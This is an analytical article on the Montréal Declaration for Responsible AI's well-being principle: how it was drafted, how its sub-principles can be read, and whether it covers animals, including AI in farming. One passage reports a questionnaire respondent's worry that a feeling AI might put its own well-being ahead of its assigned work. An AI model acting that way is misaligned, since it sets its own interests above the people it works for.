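# The Montreal Declaration's Well-Being Principle and Its Inclusion of All Sentient Beings

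## How the principle was drafted, 2017 to 2018

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018) sets out ten ethical principles for those who build, use or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Université de Montréal issued it on 4 December 2018 in collaboration with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Mila, a Montréal AI research institute. The first principle concerns well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the being who lives it. Under this principle, the development and use of AI systems (any software, connected object or robot that uses AI algorithms) "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good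 or bad to it.

Université de Montréal addresses the Montreal Declaration, which is voluntary, to public and private stakeholders and to local, national and international policymakers. The ten principles are not ranked, so well-being is listed first but has no priority over the others. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who co-directed the public consultation, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the consultation aimed to develop principles and draw up policy recommendations. According to his testimony on openparliament.ca, it produced 10 principles, 60 sub-principles and 35 recommendations.

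### The preliminary version of November 2017

The Declaration began at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which the university and the Fonds de recherche du Québec held at Montréal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. Travers (2017), in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, put attendance at about 400 people from AI research, universities and government. At the end, the organisers presented a preliminary version and invited public comment. It had a short preamble and seven values (well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility), each with a one-sentence principle. Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), in *Démarche et méthodologie*, explain that the drafters kept these principles simple and easy to agree on so that the public could interpret and complete them through deliberation.

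Université de Montréal's interim report of June 2018, *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable*, reprints the whole French draft. Under its well-being principle, the development of AI "devrait ultimement viser le bien-être de tous les êtres sentients" (should ultimately aim at the well-being of all sentient beings). The next principle, on autonomy, covers only "tous les êtres humains" (all human beings). The drafters thus gave the two principles different scopes and deliberately extended the well-being principle beyond humans.

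In the preamble, the drafters wrote that intelligent machines interact with "êtres sensibles, humains ou non humains" (sentient beings, human or non-human), and might soon keep them company as a relative or friend would. They used the everyday French adjective *sensible* in that sentence and the rarer *sentient* in the principle, so both words were in the document from the start. The preamble opens with the claim that intelligence, natural or artificial, has no value in itself, and that we cannot infer an individual's moral worth from its intelligence. That claim removes one common reason for ranking humans above other animals, though the drafters did not draw this conclusion.

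The English version of the draft differed somewhat from the French. Travers reproduced the seven principles on 9 November 2017, and in that version AI "should ultimately promote the well-being of all sentient creatures". Where the English has "creatures", the French has *êtres* (beings), and where it has "promote", the French has *viser* (to aim at). The French draft used *viser* for well-being, *favoriser* for autonomy and democracy, and *promouvoir* for justice and knowledge, while the English used "promote" for all five. An argument that depends on the word "promote" therefore depends on a translation, and on a draft that the university later replaced.

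Travers' article is also a journalist's copy, not the university's own page, and it contains at least one error, placing Dilhac at the "University of Monterrey". The draft's English vocabulary was in any case unsettled. *AI Ethics*, an invitation from the Montreal AI Governance, Ethics & Safety meetup to a working session on the text, listed the first value as "wellness".

### Who wrote it

A scientific committee of nine wrote the preliminary version. Five members were from the Université de Montréal: Dilhac and Christine Tappolet of the philosophy department, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Vincent Gautrais of the law faculty and Pascale Lehoux of the school of public health. The philosopher Martin Gibert worked at the Centre de recherche en éthique and at IVADO, a Montréal data science institute where Guillaume Chicoisne also worked. The other two members were Joëlle Pineau, a computer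 scientist at McGill University, and Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. Bengio later recalled, in The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration*, that sociologists and jurists also took part in the wider process and that the text went through several versions.

There is no record of who proposed the sentience wording. The interim and final reports both credit the nine committee members jointly, without attributing parts of the text to individuals. Several members worked in ethics, but a member's opinions about animals or welfare would not be evidence that they proposed the phrase.

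### The workshops

The organisers gave the name co-construction to what followed: drafting by experts, combined with workshops, a questionnaire and written submissions from the public. It was the feature by which they set their project apart from earlier ones. The Asilomar principles, for instance, came out of a three-day conference in 2017, and more than 1,200 researchers signed them. In Montréal, Université de Montréal reported, more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders joined some fifteen workshops between February and April 2018. (The final report repeats both figures but in one place extends the period to October.)

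Some of these workshops were citizens' cafés linked to public libraries, and others were full days of discussion. Participants sat at 45 tables and discussed one scenario per table, drawn from five sectors: education, justice, health, work and the smart city. One smart-city scenario concerned self-driving cars and the fair sharing of the street, and one work scenario concerned a company restructuring. Participants first identified ethical issues that might arise in 2025, then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020 that could address them.

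Responsibility was a priority at 29 of the 45 tables, autonomy at 26, privacy at 25 and well-being at 23. A table could evidently name several priorities, since these counts add up to 103. The organisers also found that well-being was an implicit concern at every table, whatever priorities its members chose.

By well-being, participants meant human flourishing. Université de Montréal describes a shared wish for a just and equitable society in which everyone can develop, and a call, in all sectors, to keep a good human and emotional relationship between experts and the people they serve. The concern is for people such as patients facing a diagnostic system or pupils facing a teaching program. None of the five sectors was chiefly about animals, and the organisers left the environment for a later round that was to begin in September 2018. The 23 tables are good evidence that participants cared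 about well-being, but little evidence that they wanted the principle to extend to other species.

The organisers' account of their purpose shifts in the same way. The final report includes the instruction to increase the well-being of sentient beings and, a few lines later, the aim of ensuring that AI serves fundamental human interests. Dilhac and Abrassart do not comment on the difference.

### The questionnaire and the submissions

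People could also respond in writing, and here the organisers did ask about animals. *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) summarises these responses. Gibert had helped to draft the text that respondents were commenting on. The online questionnaire had 35 questions, five for each of the seven principles. Eighty-three people responded, 17 of them English speakers. Several had advanced knowledge of AI, and all had volunteered, so the answers are a poor guide to public opinion in Québec. Gibert describes the majorities on the well-being questions in words, without counts.

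The first question was how AI could contribute to well-being. Respondents hoped it would improve health care, help older and disabled people, and relieve people of dangerous or repetitive work. Some expected AI to reduce environmental damage, while one pointed to AI's own ecological footprint. The other four questions covered much more than human welfare.

One question was whether an autonomous weapon may kill a human being or an animal. A very large majority answered no, often with exclamation marks. A few would allow the killing of animals, but not humans, to control a population, and one respondent raised the case of an escaped tiger that endangers the public. Another rejected any special rule for machines and said an autonomous weapon could kill a human or an animal wherever a human or another creature could acceptably do so.

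The next question was whether an AI may control a slaughterhouse. Most respondents again said no, though more said yes than to the question about weapons. Many objectors worried that automation would distance people still further from the act of killing, or let them hide behind a robot to which they had handed a morally reprehensible task. Supporters argued that an AI might prevent mistreatment of the animals, reduce their stress and improve hygiene. One objector granted that conditions might improve slightly but expected the practice to last longer, since people could more easily ignore it. Another would let an AI run the cutting and packing but not the killing. Several respondents asked whether slaughterhouses are acceptable at all, with or without AI.

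Respondents were wary when asked whether to entrust a lake, a forest or the Earth's atmosphere to an AI, but not all were hostile to the idea. Some thought people knew too little to judge the long-term effects of an AI's decisions. Others hoped an AI manager would be incorruptible, and preferred that it work alongside humans. Respondents disagreed most over the last question, whether to develop AIs capable of feeling well-being. A sentient AI might understand humans and other sentient beings better, but it might also put its own well-being ahead of its assigned work. Many thought simulated empathy would be enough. One respondent was concerned for the AI itself, because a being that can feel well-being can presumably also feel ill-being.

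These answers show that respondents were willing to discuss the treatment of animals as a moral question about AI. None of the five questions was about whether the principle should cover all sentient beings, so the answers cannot be counted as a vote on the principle.

Written submissions came from individuals and from bodies such as Québec's access-to-information commission and its professional order of engineers, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec. According to Gibert, none of them challenged the inclusion of all sentient beings. The Montreal AI Ethics Meetup and the rapporteurs of an evening discussion at the Université du Québec à Montréal adopted the inclusion as their own position, and Lise Parent, who wrote individually, raised the issue of AI interfering with animal life. Gibert suggests that this is perhaps a sign of changing attitudes to animals. He is right to be cautious, because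 most submissions dealt at greater length with other matters, especially privacy, and not mentioning the phrase doesn't amount to endorsing it.

Gibert found hints in three submissions that life itself, including plants and ecosystems, should count morally. He thought they were too undeveloped to be a settled position and might reflect only a concern for the environment for humans' sake. The idea that an AI able to feel would deserve moral consideration also recurred, though Gibert called it very speculative given the systems of the time.

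Other comments addressed what the principle should require. The meetup group proposed that it call for reducing suffering instead of promoting well-being. Gibert connects this proposal with negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. The group also wanted the principle to be simple, easy to understand and open to future interpretation. Pierre Musseau, drawing on the philosopher Ruwen Ogien, argued that AI development should aim at not harming others and leave self-improvement aside. The order of engineers thought the principle fit well with its code of ethics, which requires engineers to consider the effects of their work on the environment and on the life, health and property of every person. The code has no equivalent of "all sentient beings", but the order did not object to the phrase.

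### What changed by December 2018

The final text kept the value and its place at the head of the list, and changed almost everything else about the sentence.

| | Preliminary version, November 2017 | Declaration, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Beings covered, in French | *êtres sentients* | *êtres sensibles* |
| Beings covered, in English | sentient creatures | sentient beings |
| What AI is to do | should ultimately aim at well-being (in English, "promote" it) | must permit the growth of well-being |
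| Activities covered | development of AI | development and use of AIS |
| Preamble | sentient beings, "human or non-human" | phrase absent |
| Sub-principles on well-being | none | five |
| Principles in total | seven | ten |

The change from *sentients* to *sensibles* in Université de Montréal's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) is smaller than it looks. The drafters had already used *sensibles* in the 2017 preamble, Gibert treated the two adjectives as equivalent in his summary, and the English text kept "sentient" throughout. No published reason for the change is on record, but the drafters may have chosen *sensibles* because it was more familiar. Médias citoyens Diois' *L'appel de quatre cents philosophes* (2022), a call against animal exploitation signed by philosophers, still put *sentients* in quotation marks and explained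 that it meant able to feel pleasure and pain. *Sensible* needs no such definition, though in ordinary French it can also mean merely sensitive.

The drafters also gave no stated reason for removing "human or non-human" from the preamble. That phrase was the only place where they had spelled out that sentient beings include non-humans, and the inclusion of non-humans has since depended on the word "all" and the meaning of "sentient". The five sub-principles that Université de Montréal lists under the new sentence mostly concern people's living conditions, preferences and stress.

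The reasons for the growth from seven principles to ten are better documented. Dilhac and Abrassart report that the workshop tables had treated justice as two separate problems, discrimination and the fair sharing of AI's benefits, so the final text has one principle on the inclusion of diversity and another on equity. Worries about trust and reliability led to a principle of caution, and AI's use of material and natural resources led to one on sustainable development. Participants' demand for explainable decisions did not become a separate principle, and knowledge was dropped from the headings. Dilhac and Abrassart write that in selecting the principles, the team tried to cover the priority issues, balance the values and keep the text coherent, and that there is no ready-made formula for this.

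Dilhac and Abrassart come closest to explaining the new verb, "permit", when they discuss how values differ from principles. A value such as well-being or autonomy is something that matters, and a principle states how people should relate to it. They write that the right relation to autonomy is respect or protection, while the right relation to well-being is "maximisation", meaning that we must increase the well-being of sentient beings. This explains the word "growth", which was not in the 2017 sentence, but not "permit", which is a weaker demand than "maximise". They give no reason for choosing that word.

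## What the principle requires: its wording and five sub-principles

The well-being principle is a single sentence followed by five numbered sub-principles. Under that sentence, the development and use of AI systems (AIS) "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings" or, in Université de Montréal's French text, "doivent permettre d'accroître le bien-être de tous les êtres sensibles". The two versions differ at several points, and neither contains a clause giving one language priority.

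"Development and use" covers both the company that builds a system and the employer or hospital that runs it. "Must" (*doivent*) expresses an obligation, even though the document is voluntary.

### "Permit the growth of"

"Growth" means a rise above the present level, so the principle concerns more than preserving existing well-being. "Permit" is more ambiguous, because in English it can mean merely not preventing something. The French *permettre de*, with a tool as its subject, usually means making something possible, so the French wording requires slightly more of a developer.

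The choice of verb changes what the principle would require of, for example, a company designing a reading tutor for schools. If the company only had to avoid harm, a tutor that taught nothing would pass as long as it left no pupil worse off. The same tutor would satisfy "permit" in the weak sense, provided it did not displace lessons that would have helped. It would fail if "permit" means "make possible", because the company would then have to give pupils a real chance to improve, though it would not have to ensure that they did. Under a duty to promote well-being, the company would have to make pupils' progress one of its aims and revise a tutor that brought none. Under a duty to maximise well-being, even a good tutor would fail if the company could have built a better one.

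Although Dilhac and Abrassart wrote of maximisation, the adopted sentence does not require developers to choose the best available design. In *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, Luccioni and Bengio (2019) compare the Declaration with the guidelines of the IEEE, an engineers' professional association. They write that the IEEE goes further by asking developers to adopt "increased human well-being as a primary success criterion", in place of isolated measures such as accuracy. Bengio helped write the Declaration, which makes his view that its requirement is weaker somewhat more credible. The IEEE's wording is narrower, however, because it covers only humans.

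The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* quotes the Montréal principle and offers, for illustration, "an even stronger statement" in which the "main objective" of AI must be to enhance the flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment, now and in the future. Under that version a developer could not put profit or speed first, whereas the Declaration allows other main objectives as long as the system permits well-being to grow.

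### Well-being without a definition

The Declaration ends with a glossary of 23 terms, including "filter bubble" and "rebound effect", but neither it nor the French *lexique* defines "well-being" or "sentient being". Readers have to infer what well-being is from the preamble and the sub-principles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Derek Parfit set out this scheme in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it standard now but argues for a more expansive one.

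Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine shows how the theories differ. A person plugged into the machine has every experience of writing a great novel but writes nothing. If only pleasure matters, the person's life may be going very well. A desire theorist can reply that this person wanted to write a novel, not to have the experience of writing one. An objective list theorist can reply that the person's life lacks real achievement.

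The sub-principles draw on all three families.

| | English | French | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | must help individuals | *doivent permettre aux individus* | living conditions, health, working conditions |
| 1.2 | must allow individuals | *doivent permettre aux individus* | preferences, short of harm to other sentient beings |
| 1.3 | must allow people | *doivent permettre aux individus* | mental and physical capacities |
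| 1.4 | must not become | *ne doivent pas constituer* | ill-being, with one exception |
| 1.5 | should not contribute | *ne devrait pas contribuer* | stress, anxiety, digital harassment |

Sub-principle 1.1 best fits an objective-list theory of well-being, since health and decent conditions can be good for people who give them little thought. A hedonist could also accept it, because illness and bad working conditions usually cause suffering. The English "help" suggests active assistance, but the French uses *permettre* ("to allow"), as it does in the principle's main sentence.

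**1.2** is closest to a desire theory, especially in French, where AIS must let individuals *satisfaire* (satisfy) their preferences rather than just "pursue" them, as in the English. Economists came to favour preferences because people's choices reveal them, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. But satisfied preferences can be a poor guide to a good life. Parfit imagined a free, highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure and creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Each dose would satisfy that craving, but nobody has a good reason to start taking the drug. An app that created an urge to check it and then satisfied the urge would raise the same problem.

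The limit in 1.2 is harm to others. In the French, harm to even one other sentient being (*un autre être sensible*) is enough, and neither version makes an exception for minor harms or large benefits. Suppose a navigation app gives drivers the faster route they prefer by sending them down a quiet street, exposing residents to noise and fumes. If that counts as harm to the residents, 1.2 does not support the drivers' preference, however many drivers there are.

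**1.3** concerns exercising mental and physical capacities. It resembles perfectionism, the view that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. The verb "allow" brings it closer to the capability approach, which *The Capability Approach* describes as concerned with the freedom to achieve well-being. Capabilities are what people can do and be if they choose, such as travelling or being educated, and functionings are the capabilities they have realised. On this reading, developers must leave people the opportunity to use their abilities but need not make them use it.

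**1.4** prohibits AIS from becoming "a source of ill-being" unless this allows greater well-being than could be achieved by other means. Ill-being means that a life goes badly, which different theories explain as pain, frustrated desires, or things that are bad for someone whether or not they involve pain or frustrated desire.

**1.5** concerns states of mind, which fits a hedonist view of well-being, and is the only one of the five that uses "should" instead of "must". Its English and French versions differ in scope. In English, only the sense of harassment has to come from "one's digital environment", so stress from a warehouse line sped up by AI would count. In French, *liés à l'environnement numérique* (linked to the digital environment) applies to the stress and anxiety too.

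The Declaration does not commit signatories to a theory of well-being, although two of the philosophers who helped draft it have published on the subject. Railton has written about accounts that count only the desires a fully informed person would have, and Tappolet, with a co-author, about explaining well-being through fittingness. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support flourishing as well as avoid harm, suggests that choosing a theory may matter little in practice, because developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, which in turn brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but the theories would still differ on whether a companion chatbot that pleased its user and left them friendless had made that person better off.

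The preamble leans somewhat towards capacities. It starts from the belief that human beings seek to fulfil their potential by freely exercising their emotional, moral and intellectual capacities, and readers are to interpret the principles with the protection of fundamental human capacities in mind. The English version adds human "goals", which the French omits. This guidance fits poorly with a principle about all sentient beings. The Declaration also leaves open whether one account of well-being holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that one does, though some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, have argued for different accounts for humans and other animals.

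### Whose gain can justify whose loss?

The exception in 1.4 applies only if the resulting well-being is greater and could not be attained otherwise. Neither version specifies whether the one who suffers must also be the one who gains. A patient who accepts a painful treatment for later health both suffers and gains, but when one person suffers and another gains, the exception could be read as either allowing or ruling out the harm.

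The main sentence can be read in two ways, since "the well-being of all sentient beings" can refer to a combined total or to the well-being of each. The aggregate reading requires more well-being in total, so gains to some can outweigh losses to others, while the individual reading requires that no sentient being end up worse off.

In an invented example, a company with 200 workers is choosing between two systems to schedule their shifts. The first raises the well-being of 150 workers by 2 units each and lowers that of the other 50 by 1 unit each, for a net gain of 300 − 50 = 250. The second harms no one and gains 180. The aggregate reading of 1.4 allows the first system, because its net gain is larger and the company has no harmless way to reach 250. The individual reading forbids it, because 50 workers end up worse off and the benefit goes to their colleagues.

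The condition "not otherwise attainable" can change the first of these results. Suppose the 50 lose out because they always get the night shifts, and the company could rotate those shifts at no cost. If the total stayed at 250, each worker would gain 1.25 units on average and nobody would lose overall. Even the aggregate reading would then forbid the original system, because a harmless one would produce just as much well-being.

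The French wording is also stricter because the exception applies only if the ill-being itself (*ce dernier*) makes the greater well-being possible, whereas in English, "it" can refer to the AI system. The 50 workers' loss arguably helps to produce the gain if they lose out because they take the shifts that others avoid. But if they lose out because the software keeps sending them confusing alerts, their loss contributes nothing to the gain, and the French exception doesn't apply on either reading.

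Economists have long faced the same choice. Under the Pareto principle, which is close to the individual reading, a change is an improvement only if everyone gains or, in a weaker version, if some gain and nobody loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that most public policies hurt someone, so this principle generally provides no basis for judging them. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a more permissive test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. The first scheduling system passes this test, with gains of 300 against losses of 50. The standard objection is that the losers are still worse off unless someone actually compensates them, and if someone does, the change satisfies the Pareto principle and Kaldor's test is unnecessary.

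Moral philosophers also disagree about adding up benefits. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject, and they compare people's complaints one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a case of Parfit's in which we can spare one person 100 days of pain or spare each of many others 10 days. If there are more than ten others, helping them prevents more pain in total, yet Parfit thought most people would help the one. Another case, in which a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another, counts against ignoring numbers. All six have the same complaint about being left to drown, so comparing complaints one by one seems to lead to tossing a coin, but most people would save the five. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*,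 defends a compromise, a partly aggregative standard that starts from what can be justified to individuals.

One-by-one comparison is also less strict than the individual reading of 1.4. If well-being is all that counts, the first scheduling system passes a comparison with no system, because a worker who loses 1 unit has a weaker complaint than one who would forgo 2. But it fails a comparison with the harmless alternative. If the alternative's 180 units are spread evenly, each worker gains 0.9. Switching to it would then leave a worker who loses under the first system 1.9 units better off, and a worker who gains under the first system only 1.1 units worse off.

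The Declaration supports both readings. Dilhac and Abrassart's "maximisation" favours the aggregate reading, while the limit in 1.2, which concerns harm to a single being, favours the individual one. The preamble's warning that "numbers cannot determine what has moral value" is also a reason to hesitate before settling the matter by adding up units.

### How the other principles change the verdict

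According to Université de Montréal, the Declaration's principles are unranked, but a reader may give one more weight than another depending on the circumstances. Readers must interpret the principles consistently, and as a general rule, where one principle applies sets the limits of where another applies. Different interpretations are acceptable if they are coherent.

For example, Dilhac told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that privacy may count for less in medicine if two conditions hold. The use of private data must help to improve patients' health, which falls under well-being, and the patients must consent, which falls under autonomy.

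The equity principle could reverse either verdict on the scheduling system. It forbids AIS from creating or reinforcing discrimination (6.1) and requires AI development to benefit everyone by reducing social inequalities and vulnerabilities (6.3). If the 50 workers who lose out were the company's lowest-paid, or mostly members of one ethnic group, these requirements would count heavily against the first system even on the aggregate reading. If the 50 were senior staff who had always taken the best shifts, and the 150 were workers in insecure jobs who had always taken the worst, equity would favour the first system. Someone who read 1.4 as applying to each individual would then have to weigh a small loss to the better-off against a fairer workplace.

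Under the autonomy principle, AIS must not impose a particular lifestyle on people through oppressive surveillance, evaluation or incentives (2.2). If the harmless alternative gained its 180 units by tracking workers' sleep and penalising late nights, the company might have to reject it despite its better record on well-being, and the first system could then be the best one left. If the 50 workers had freely agreed to the worse shifts in return for extra pay, the objection on their behalf would be weaker, and they might not be worse off at all.

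The rules identify what to consider in a decision, but they include no weights and no procedure for settling disagreements. Two companies with the same figures could therefore choose different systems and both defend their choice from the text. The demand for coherence still rules out some defences. For example, a company cannot add up gains across its workforce when the total favours the system it wants, then count individual losses when the total favours another system.

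## Which beings the principle covers

Read plainly, "all sentient beings" includes every animal that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Any evidence for limiting the principle to humans must come from elsewhere in the Declaration. There is some, but the evidence for including animals is stronger.

### The case from the text

The Montreal Declaration uses narrower terms in other principles than in the well-being principle. In Université de Montréal's English text, the autonomy principle concerns "people's autonomy", the solidarity principle concerns bonds "among people and generations", and under 9.1 only "human beings" can bear responsibility for decisions. The well-being principle refers to "sentient beings" and repeats the term in 1.2, which lets individuals pursue their preferences as long as they do not harm "other sentient beings". "Other people" would have been the natural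 phrase if the principle were meant to cover only humans. The Declaration also uses a term from animal ethics in 4.5, "non-human animals", which treats humans as one kind of animal. However, that is its only mention of animals, and it concerns robots that resemble them.

Parts of the Declaration support a narrower reading. The preamble concentrates on human potential and capacities and no longer contains the words "human or non-human". The stated purpose of the principles is to promote "the fundamental interests of people and groups". Most of the sub-principles on well-being concern individuals or people, and 1.4 permits ill-being that allows "us" to achieve something better. The project's website has a still narrower standing description of the Declaration, which appears on the page *Conference on AI Ethics by Martin Gibert and Yoshua Bengio, at UQAM* and gives the aim as "the well-being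 of all people".

Some of this evidence is absent from Université de Montréal's French text. In 1.3, the French keeps *individus* where the English switches to "people", and an animal can be an *individu*. In 1.4, the French has the impersonal *l'on* (one) instead of "us". Even in English, "us" refers to those who bring about the greater well-being, and others could enjoy it too.

The preamble is harder to set aside, but it gives the reason for having principles, and a rule can cover more cases than the reason behind it. For example, a city's pesticide ban meant to protect children would still apply on land where no child ever goes. Confining the principle to humans requires treating "all sentient beings" as a mistake or a rhetorical flourish, while including animals only requires accepting that the drafters wrote little about what animals are owed. If animals are included, 1.2 limits harm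 to them and 1.4 gives them some protection from ill-being, but the active help in 1.1 reaches them only if they count as "individuals".

### *Êtres sensibles* and Québec's law on animals

Québec had put the phrase "sentient beings" into law three years before the Declaration. In December 2015 its National Assembly passed Bill 54 by 109 votes to none, according to CTV News' *Quebec MNAs pass animal welfare law in unanimous vote*. The bill added article 898.1 to the Civil Code, which begins: "Animals are not things. They are sentient beings and have biological needs" (Gazette officielle du Québec, *An Act to improve the legal situation of animals*, 2016). Québec was the first Canadian jurisdiction to formally recognise animals as sentient, and Humane Canada's *Recognizing Sentience in Law* credits a campaign led by the Montreal SPCA, an animal protection charity. Martin Gibert, who later helped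 draft the Declaration, had helped the charity launch a manifesto demanding the change, according to Modern Dog's *One Year After the Launch of the Animals Are Not Things Manifesto*.

The French version of the article, printed beside the English in Global Animal Law's *Animal laws at national level*, uses *êtres doués de sensibilité* (beings endowed with sensibility) rather than the Declaration's *êtres sensibles*. According to *La sensibilité de l'être animal à travers le prisme du droit québécois* (Morello, 2023), the legislature rejected *êtres sensibles*, and it presumably avoided *sentient* because few French speakers knew the word. Until 2020, the Larousse dictionary did not distinguish *sensibilité*, an organism's ability to react to stimuli, from *sentience*, the capacity to feel such things as pain and well-being. In the first sense, *êtres sensibles* could include a plant that turns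 towards the light, which the English "sentient" excludes.

The law makes it unlikely that the drafters, working in Québec, used "sentient beings" without thinking of animals. It also shows how little recognising animals as sentient can change. Under the second paragraph of 898.1, property rules still apply to animals. The animal welfare act that Québec passed with it exempts farming, veterinary medicine, teaching and research where people follow generally recognised practices. Morello cites official figures of more than 45 million animals affected in 2013, and an estimate of 203 million a year that accounts for the short lives of farmed animals.

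In 2019 Québec's Court of Appeal ruled on Montréal's order to put down a dog that had injured four children and two adults. The judges held that article 898.1 of the Civil Code of Québec sets a standard of conduct for everyone who deals with animals, so a city that orders such a killing must carry it out in a way that respects the animal's sensibility. On that reasoning, the article does not stop the city from ordering the killing. As written, the Declaration's principle is broader than the law because the Declaration has no exemption for farming or research, but nobody can enforce the principle.

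### From sentience to moral status

The usual philosophical argument for including animals has three premises: sentient beings have interests, those interests count regardless of species, and AI affects them. If these premises are true, the people who build and use AI must take those interests into account.

The first premise is based on the idea that pain is bad for whoever is in it. A dog, unlike a stone, has a stake in not being kicked. The philosopher François Kammerer doubts that sentience can play this moral role. According to the summary *Ethics without sentience*, he argues that a materialist must accept one of two views. Either consciousness as we ordinarily conceive it is an illusion, so nothing is strictly sentient, or it is a physical process with no definite boundary, which makes it a poor place to draw a moral line. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*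 defends the moral relevance of sentience against arguments of this kind. A shorter reply may be enough for the Montréal principle. If Kammerer's argument worked, it would also undermine the usual explanation of why human pain matters. Any replacement would have to explain why a patient's agony matters, and it would be surprising if that explanation didn't also apply to a dog's.

The premise is also a weaker claim than some philosophers make. *Defending Sentientism* argues that the capacity for good or bad feelings is necessary for moral status and typically sufficient. Including animals requires only that this capacity be sufficient.

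More people reject the second premise. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant base moral status on personhood, the ability to reason and act on principles. Kant himself thought that people owe animals nothing directly, although cruelty to animals may make people crueller to one another. Some contract theorists reach a similar conclusion because they treat morality as a set of rules that rational parties would accept for mutual benefit, and animals cannot bargain over such rules.

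Kantian and contract theories both have trouble explaining why we protect people with advanced dementia for their own sake, since these people may no longer be able to reason or bargain. A contract theorist can appoint trustees to speak for them, but then has to explain why a hen cannot have a trustee too. A Kantian can reply that humans belong to a species whose members normally reason, but this makes the treatment of one being depend on the abilities of others.

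Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) reject the idea that moral status derives from any property, such as consciousness, sentience or rationality, and start from relations and responsibility instead. Their view does not favour only humans, because people have relationships with animals too, and it fits the common belief that people owe more to their own dog than to a stranger's. But if moral status depended on relationships alone, a stray that nobody cared about would have no claim on anyone, even though strays need protection most. Relationships seem better at explaining why we owe extra to some beings than why we owe anything to the others.

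A more moderate critic grants that animals' interests count but gives them less weight. *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection* (Blog of the APA, 2026) sets out a scale of this kind, with five levels of moral weight. It starts from the philosopher Gary Varner's distinction between persons, near-persons and the merely sentient, then adds "far-persons" between the last two and insensate creatures such as sponges at the bottom.

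Someone who believes in equal consideration can accept part of this. A person with plans for next year may have a stronger interest in staying alive than an animal with no conception of next year. But if a burn hurts a pig as much as it hurts a person, both have the same interest in avoiding it, and species alone is a weak reason to discount the pig's. Even a steep discount would not make animals' interests negligible. If an hour of a hen's pain counted for a tenth of an hour of a person's, a faulty ventilation system that caused 20,000 hens an hour of pain each would do as much harm as 2,000 hours of human pain.

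The third premise is mostly a matter of fact. Sorbonne Université's *Éthique animale et éthique de l'IA* (2023), a call for papers for a workshop that Gibert co-organised, lists driving systems, recommendation algorithms and image generators among the technologies to assess for their effects on animals. Cars and farms were hurting animals long before AI, but AI changes what people can prevent. A human driver may be unable to react to a hedgehog at night. If a self-driving car could detect the hedgehog and its designers chose not to make it brake, the death would result partly from their choice. Designers still have to make trade-offs, since a car that stopped for every insect would be useless.

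Together these premises support a duty to take animals' interests into account, but they do not show that AI must permit every animal's well-being to grow. The Montréal sentence therefore requires more than the usual argument for it supports.

### Farms and slaughterhouses

The principle would have its largest effects in farming. Farmers can already buy systems that track animals' temperature, breathing, movement and sound, and flag disease or lameness before a person would notice. *Action IA* (2024), the proceedings of an industry day in Montréal, describes WELL-E, a Québec research chair that works on dairy cows. Its researchers use computer vision and machine learning to detect changes in welfare early. They say that improving welfare also helps profit, because cows that fare better live longer. They also want farms to concentrate resources on the animals most likely to succeed in the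 long term, which could leave a sickly cow with less care.

In *The dangers of AI farming*, Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch accept that automated monitoring can help individual animals but expect it to favour the worst kinds of farm. Chickens raised for meat fare worse in cages than in large barns. Workers have to climb through ammonia-laden air to find sick birds in cages stacked four tiers high, so automation saves more labour there than in a barn. Those savings could make cage farming cheaper and increase its share of the market.

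Monitoring could improve conditions for caged chickens, yet chickens could still fare worse on average if more of them were kept in cages. Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring raises a caged chicken's welfare from 2 points to 3, while a barn chicken's stays at 6. If half of all chickens live in cages at first, the average is 4. If the share in cages then rises to 80 per cent, the average falls to 3.6.

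On the aggregate reading, that fall would count against the technology if the number of chickens stayed the same. It might not count on the individual reading, because each caged bird is better off than it would have been in the same cage without monitoring. A developer could also argue that the cage, not the software, is the "source of ill-being" under 1.4. This defence is weaker under the principle's main sentence, which covers the use of a system as well as its design.

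Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch want rules specific enough to settle such cases. They say companies should not use AI to justify tighter stocking or a shift to cages, should publish the welfare problems their systems detect, and should be held accountable for the ones they ignore. They also want farmers to keep making the decisions they make now. They criticize general AI principles as too vague to constrain farming, and the same criticism can be made of the Montréal principle.

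It is also unclear whether 9.3 applies to automated slaughterhouses. Under 9.3, "the decision to kill must always be made by human beings", and nobody may transfer responsibility for it to an AIS. The drafters did not specify whose death they meant. They may have been thinking of weapons, but they limited 9.2 to decisions affecting "a person's life" and put no such limit in 9.3. Their questionnaire had also asked about slaughterhouses. The wording can therefore be read as including animals at least as naturally as excluding them.

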